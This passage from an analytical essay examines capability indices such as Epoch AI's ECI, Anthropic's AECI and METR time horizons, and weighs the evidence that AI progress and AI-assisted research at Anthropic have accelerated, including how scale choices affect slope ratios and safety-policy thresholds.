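The Bayesian ECI weights benchmarks more subtly, by counting noisy ones less. A benchmark of an unusual skill will often disagree with the others, and a statistical model with a single capability dimension can only treat that disagreement as noise. The index may therefore give the least weight to the skills that the fewest benchmarks test. Epoch AI says that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field.

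### Whether skills will keep rising together

Defenders of a single score can answer that models that are better at one skill tend to be better at others, so the choice of weights makes little difference in practice. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks that had enough models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was still 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, compared with 0.79 for pairs within a category.

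Perfectly matched skills would make the defence complete. If coding skill were always a + bm, with b positive, any weighted sum of the two skills would be

um + v(a + bm) = (u + vb)m + va

If the skills rise linearly with each other, changing the weights u and v changes only the zero and the unit, so every mix of benchmarks gives the same interval scale. A shared order isn't enough to guarantee this. In the table of three invented models, the models have the same order in mathematics and coding, so the rank correlation is 1, but whether progress speeds up still depends on the mix. High rank correlations are therefore better evidence of a common ranking than of common intervals.

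Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why skills rise together, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

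Some of the correlation comes from how developers build and release models. Krakauer points out that developers train on overlapping internet text, optimise for known benchmarks and design each model to improve on its predecessors. Later models are then better than earlier ones at everything, even if no common ability is responsible. In *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch AI likewise warns that correlations are higher for benchmarks with few results spread over a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

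Model size also explains part of the pattern, but apparently not all of it. In the Oxford thesis, the average rank correlation between BIG-Bench Hard tasks was 0.64, and 0.48 after controlling for size. The remaining correlation could come from a common ability, or from better data and training methods that help on many tasks at once.

Krakauer also looked for signs that skills are becoming less correlated. On four benchmarks, the largest component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release specialised reasoning models. Four models are far too few to establish a trend. Some of these benchmarks were also close to saturated by then, which by itself lowers correlations.

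Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though such training might still generalise well. A more direct test would be to find an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and see whether scores on it follow the general dimension. But outsiders can't tell which benchmarks are unusual, because they don't know what the models saw in training.

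A single capability score could still work after developers' priorities changed if skills improve together because they share an underlying ability. If they improve together only because developers work on all of them at once, the score works only while that continues. If a developer then spent a year on coding alone, its next model's gain on the scale would depend mainly on how many of the benchmarks tested coding.

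## What the scales say about whether AI progress has sped up

Since late 2024, developers have concentrated on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and have particularly targeted mathematics and programming. Several capability scores began to rise faster at about the same time. Judging whether progress as a whole sped up requires a scale with equal intervals, because the order of the models doesn't show how much they improved.

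As an extreme example, we could label each level of capability with the date a model first reached it. GPT-4's level would be March 2023 and GPT-5's would be August 2025. This scale keeps all the record-setting models in the right order, and progress on it has always been exactly one year per year.

### The break in 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration by fitting two joined straight lines to the capabilities of record-setting models. Their method, which also estimates the date at which the lines meet, put the break in April 2024. Capabilities rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 units a year after it. The later slope is 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the factor of 2 they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. All the models that set records after October 2024 were reasoning models.

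They compare this with METR's time horizons, whose doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024, which would make growth 1.75 times as fast on a log scale. The log scale matters because horizons measured in hours accelerate even when their doubling time is constant.

To test the method's reliability, Ho and colleagues simulated histories of models and benchmarks with a known acceleration, then ran the method on the resulting scores. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. The amount of noise mattered most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

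The method also falsely reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of histories with steady progress, with the rate ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further. They also made their invented capabilities rise along straight lines, so the experiment shows how often noise can produce a false acceleration, but not how often a stretched scale can.

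### Four measures compared

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter method, fitting eight curves to the early part of the record and checking how well each one predicts the following six months. The curves range from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It does this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics problems and an index built from WeirdML.

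On the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and then improved about two to three times as fast. Several other upward-bending curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. More frequent releases can make progress look faster, so Epoch AI repeated the analysis with daily values filled in between releases and reached the same conclusion.

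In Epoch AI's list of record ECI scores, the record among models without reasoning rose from 128.8 for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 135.8 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, or about 9.5 points a year. With reasoning models included, the record rose from 130 in June 2024 to 150 in August 2025, or nearly 18 points a year. The first rate is rough because the uncertainty intervals around these scores are several points wide.

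WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent training hasn't focused on the test's unusual conditions, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

The three measures that show acceleration are only partly independent. They mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. The ECI and the mathematics index also share benchmarks, including FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME. All four measures rely on a logistic curve, so the case for treating a scale's steps as equal is as strong for WeirdML as for the ECI. Anyone using WeirdML to measure capability would conclude that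 progress had been steady, though the ECI has the advantage of covering far more tests.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

In April 2026, Anthropic made acceleration part of its safety reporting. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's testing, Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. Anthropic fitted it to results from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable.

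Anthropic took each of its models at its best setting, kept only those that set a new company record, and fitted one straight line before a breakpoint and another after it. It chose the breakpoint by hand, trying each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the breakpoint.

This slope ratio doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit, but it does depend heavily on the last model. Suppose models follow a steady trend of 14 points a year, and the newest one is 6 points above it. Measuring the later slope from the breakpoint to the newest model gives these ratios:

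| Time from breakpoint to newest model | Gain expected from the trend | Actual gain | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 | 13 | 1.9 |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| 6 weeks | 1.75 | 7.75 | 4.4 |

One strong model can therefore produce a range like Anthropic's without any lasting change in the trend.

Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, although the ratio was relatively stable when the company removed families of benchmarks or groups of models. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so few of them helped to determine its position on the scale. The problem remained in November, when Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

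Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards, but denied that AI had doubled the pace of progress. The researchers behind the gains it could identify said that AI models had given them no significant help, though Anthropic couldn't publish the details. The slope also reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, so it can't show what Mythos Preview contributes to later models. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power for experiments, and Anthropic calculated that overall progress had less than doubled. It also followed up early reports that the model had made major research contributions, and found that these were smaller than people had first thought, or different. All four reasons concern the cause of the bend, and its size still came from the logistic fit.

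The next releases looked like a jump followed by a return to the old pace. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.7 about 1 point above the trend through Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. That trend rose by 13.6 points a year, so 5.8 points is about five months of progress. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave these scores from a new fit:

| Model | AECI | 95% interval |
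|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.5 | 156.3 to 165.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.7 | 157.4 to 167.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 |

Mythos 5.1 was above the old trend line by about as much as other recent models of its class. Anthropic inferred that Mythos Preview had raised the line once without making it steeper. But the three scores span only 2.5 points and each interval is more than 9 points wide, so the scores are weak evidence about the slope.

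Later estimates of the speed-up were higher. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports at least 1.5 times from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models. November's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), still included the AECI.

### METR's estimate of a doubling

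METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

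The published measurement uses the AECI. According to Bot Mutiny, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

METR suggested two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would be a reason to trust the comparison among its own models. Either way, using the ratio assumes that an AECI point represents the same amount of capability before and after the break.

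METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

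Mowshowitz thinks a single jump at Mythos Preview could fit the public models, but that the unreleased models in METR's graph rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted that graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit well, or 1.69 times if the change came ten weeks later. On this reading, progress sped up, but part of the 1.9 comes from a one-off gain. dprkay also suspects that indices like the AECI may be biased towards straight lines, because benchmark makers respond to new models and developers respond to new benchmarks.

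The blogger nostalgebraist, on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), disputes how the 2025 break differs from the 2024 one. On the ordinary ECI, the 2024 break was mainly an acceleration by OpenAI, whose models set most of the records at the time. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't rise until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If the two speed-ups had compounded, the best models would now be improving at four times the original pace, but they are not. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

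### What depends on the factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy uses the slope ratio as a threshold. The company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, because of what it expected from future models.

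The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the effect of METR's analysis choices or of modestly stretching the scale.

Cotra uses the factor to estimate how much AI speeds up human researchers. She treats capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Better algorithms depend on computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour, so on her assumptions the labour speed-up has to be roughly the square of the algorithmic speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, she squares a range of 2 to 3 to get 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find.

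If the true ratio were 1.4, then under the same assumptions algorithms would need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. The speed-up in labour, before the last adjustment, would be about 3. Unequal steps on the AECI would therefore cause a much larger error in the estimate for researchers.

### Whether the tests changed instead

A rival explanation is that the acceleration comes from the tests. On this account, newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average, and they favour reasoning models.

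Steeper slopes mislead people who track progress by percentage scores. If capability rises by the same amount each year, moving from a benchmark with a slope of 1 to one with a slope of 1.5 makes the yearly gain in log-odds 1.5 times as large. Ho and colleagues warn that several benchmarks saturating in quick succession may be misleading for this reason, but their equation estimates each benchmark's slope and accounts for it. If they had assumed the same slope for every benchmark, and later models had been tested only on the steeper ones, the 2024 speed-up would have looked like about 2.9 times instead of 1.95.

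Steeper slopes can therefore create a false acceleration in the fitted scores only if the fit underestimates them. This could happen because the penalty in the 2025 fit and the priors in the current ECI both lower the estimates of unusually steep slopes, and new benchmarks often have few results to counteract this. If the fit gave a benchmark a slope of 1.2 instead of its true 1.5, it would overstate the gaps between models by 25%. If that error applied to all the gains after the break, it would explain part of the 2024 result but still leave a speed-up of about 1.6 times.

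A bias towards reasoning models is harder to rule out, and steep slopes would strengthen it. In a least-squares fit to log-odds, a benchmark's influence on a model's capability is proportional to the square of its slope, so a slope of 1.5 counts 2.25 times as much as a slope of 1. Suppose there are equal numbers of old benchmarks that test knowledge and new ones that test reasoning. Knowledge keeps rising by 1 unit a year, but better training raises the yearly gain in reasoning from 1 unit to 2. The yearly gain in the fitted capability becomes

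(1 × 1 + 2.25 × 2) / (1 + 2.25) = 1.7

The index would show progress 1.7 times as fast, even though half the benchmarks showed no speedup. The acceleration in reasoning would be real, but the index would make it seem more general than it was.

The same concern applies to METR's task suite. Its long tasks separate models more sharply than its short ones, so one slope can't describe both well. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to this than a capability score, because it depends on where the curve crosses 50%, which steepness alone doesn't change.

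Unevenness in the time scale could matter more. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so steady progress should make horizons grow quickly through that range and then more slowly. Instead, growth sped up. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 5.7 months. Over the next year, up to Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled about every 3.2 months, or every 4.7 months if we take the low end of that model's interval. Correcting for the small rise in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes would make this acceleration larger.

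Models without reasoning are further evidence that steeper benchmarks don't explain the whole speed-up. They took many of the same tests, so if newer benchmarks stretched everyone's scores, these models should have sped up too. But their ECI record rose by only about 9.5 points a year after the break, compared with Ho and colleagues' slope of about 8.4 points a year from before the break, converted with the same anchors. The benchmarks may still favour reasoning models, and WeirdML's steady trend is some evidence that they do.

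### What survives a rescaling

An order-preserving rescaling changes the score for a given level of capability by the same amount for every developer, so some conclusions about speed hold even without equal intervals. In the invented example below, two developers pass three levels of capability.

| Level | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| First | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Second | Month 12 | Month 12 |
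| Third | Month 18 | Month 24 |

The developers cover the first step equally fast, but A covers the second twice as fast as B. No rescaling can make both paces steady. Depending on the rescaling, A could be steady while B slows down, or B could be steady while A speeds up, so the table shows that at least one developer's pace changed but doesn't show which.

nostalgebraist's comparison has this form. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were passing through similar levels in 2024, and only OpenAI's trend bent, no order-preserving rescaling can straighten both trends. This is better evidence than a bend in a single trend, though the data are sparse and noisy. Leads measured in time also survive. A developer that used to match its rival's best model after twelve months, and now does so after three, has gained on that rival on any scale.

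The figures of 1.95 and 1.9 depend on how the scale is spaced, as does the claim that Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in one. Whether Mythos Preview was a jump or the start of a steeper trend also depends on the spacing, since stretching the scale just below that model's level would make an ordinary release look like a jump.

Some of these accelerations would survive a larger distortion of the scale than others. The 2024 break would disappear only if a unit above it represented about half as much capability as a unit below it. In the earlier example with scores of 50%, 73% and 88%, replacing the logistic curve with a straight line reduced the ratio between two gaps by about a third. A distortion of that size would lower the 2024 ratio from 1.95 to about 1.3, which is still an acceleration, but it would lower METR's ratio for all developers from 1.4 to about 0.9, a slight slowdown.

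### Testing for faster progress

To check whether the tests have changed, researchers could take two models from before the break and measure the gap between them twice, once with only older benchmarks and once with only newer ones. They would use the slopes from the full fit both times. If the newer benchmarks stretch the scale, the gap will be larger on them. If the gaps agree, changed tests are a less likely cause of the acceleration. Old models score close to zero on many new benchmarks, so researchers would need easier questions of the same kind, and they would have to test the models before developers withdraw them.

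Matching scores, as in additive conjoint measurement, could also test for acceleration without assuming a response curve. This takes three models released a year apart and two tests of different difficulty, as in this invented example:

| Model | Harder test | Easier test |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 15% | 40% |
| Second year | 40% | 70% |
| Third year | 82% | 93% |

The second model scores the same on the harder test as the first did on the easier one, so the first year's improvement exactly made up for the harder test's extra difficulty. With steady progress, the third model would have scored 70% on the harder test, as the second did on the easier one. It scored 82%, so the second year's improvement was larger.

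The comparison assumes that capability and easiness add. Researchers would have to check this assumption with double cancellation on other models and tests. They would also need enough runs to be sure that the result wasn't due to noise. If mathematics tests showed an acceleration and tests like WeirdML didn't, researchers could conclude that progress had sped up in some skills, but not that it had sped up in general capability.
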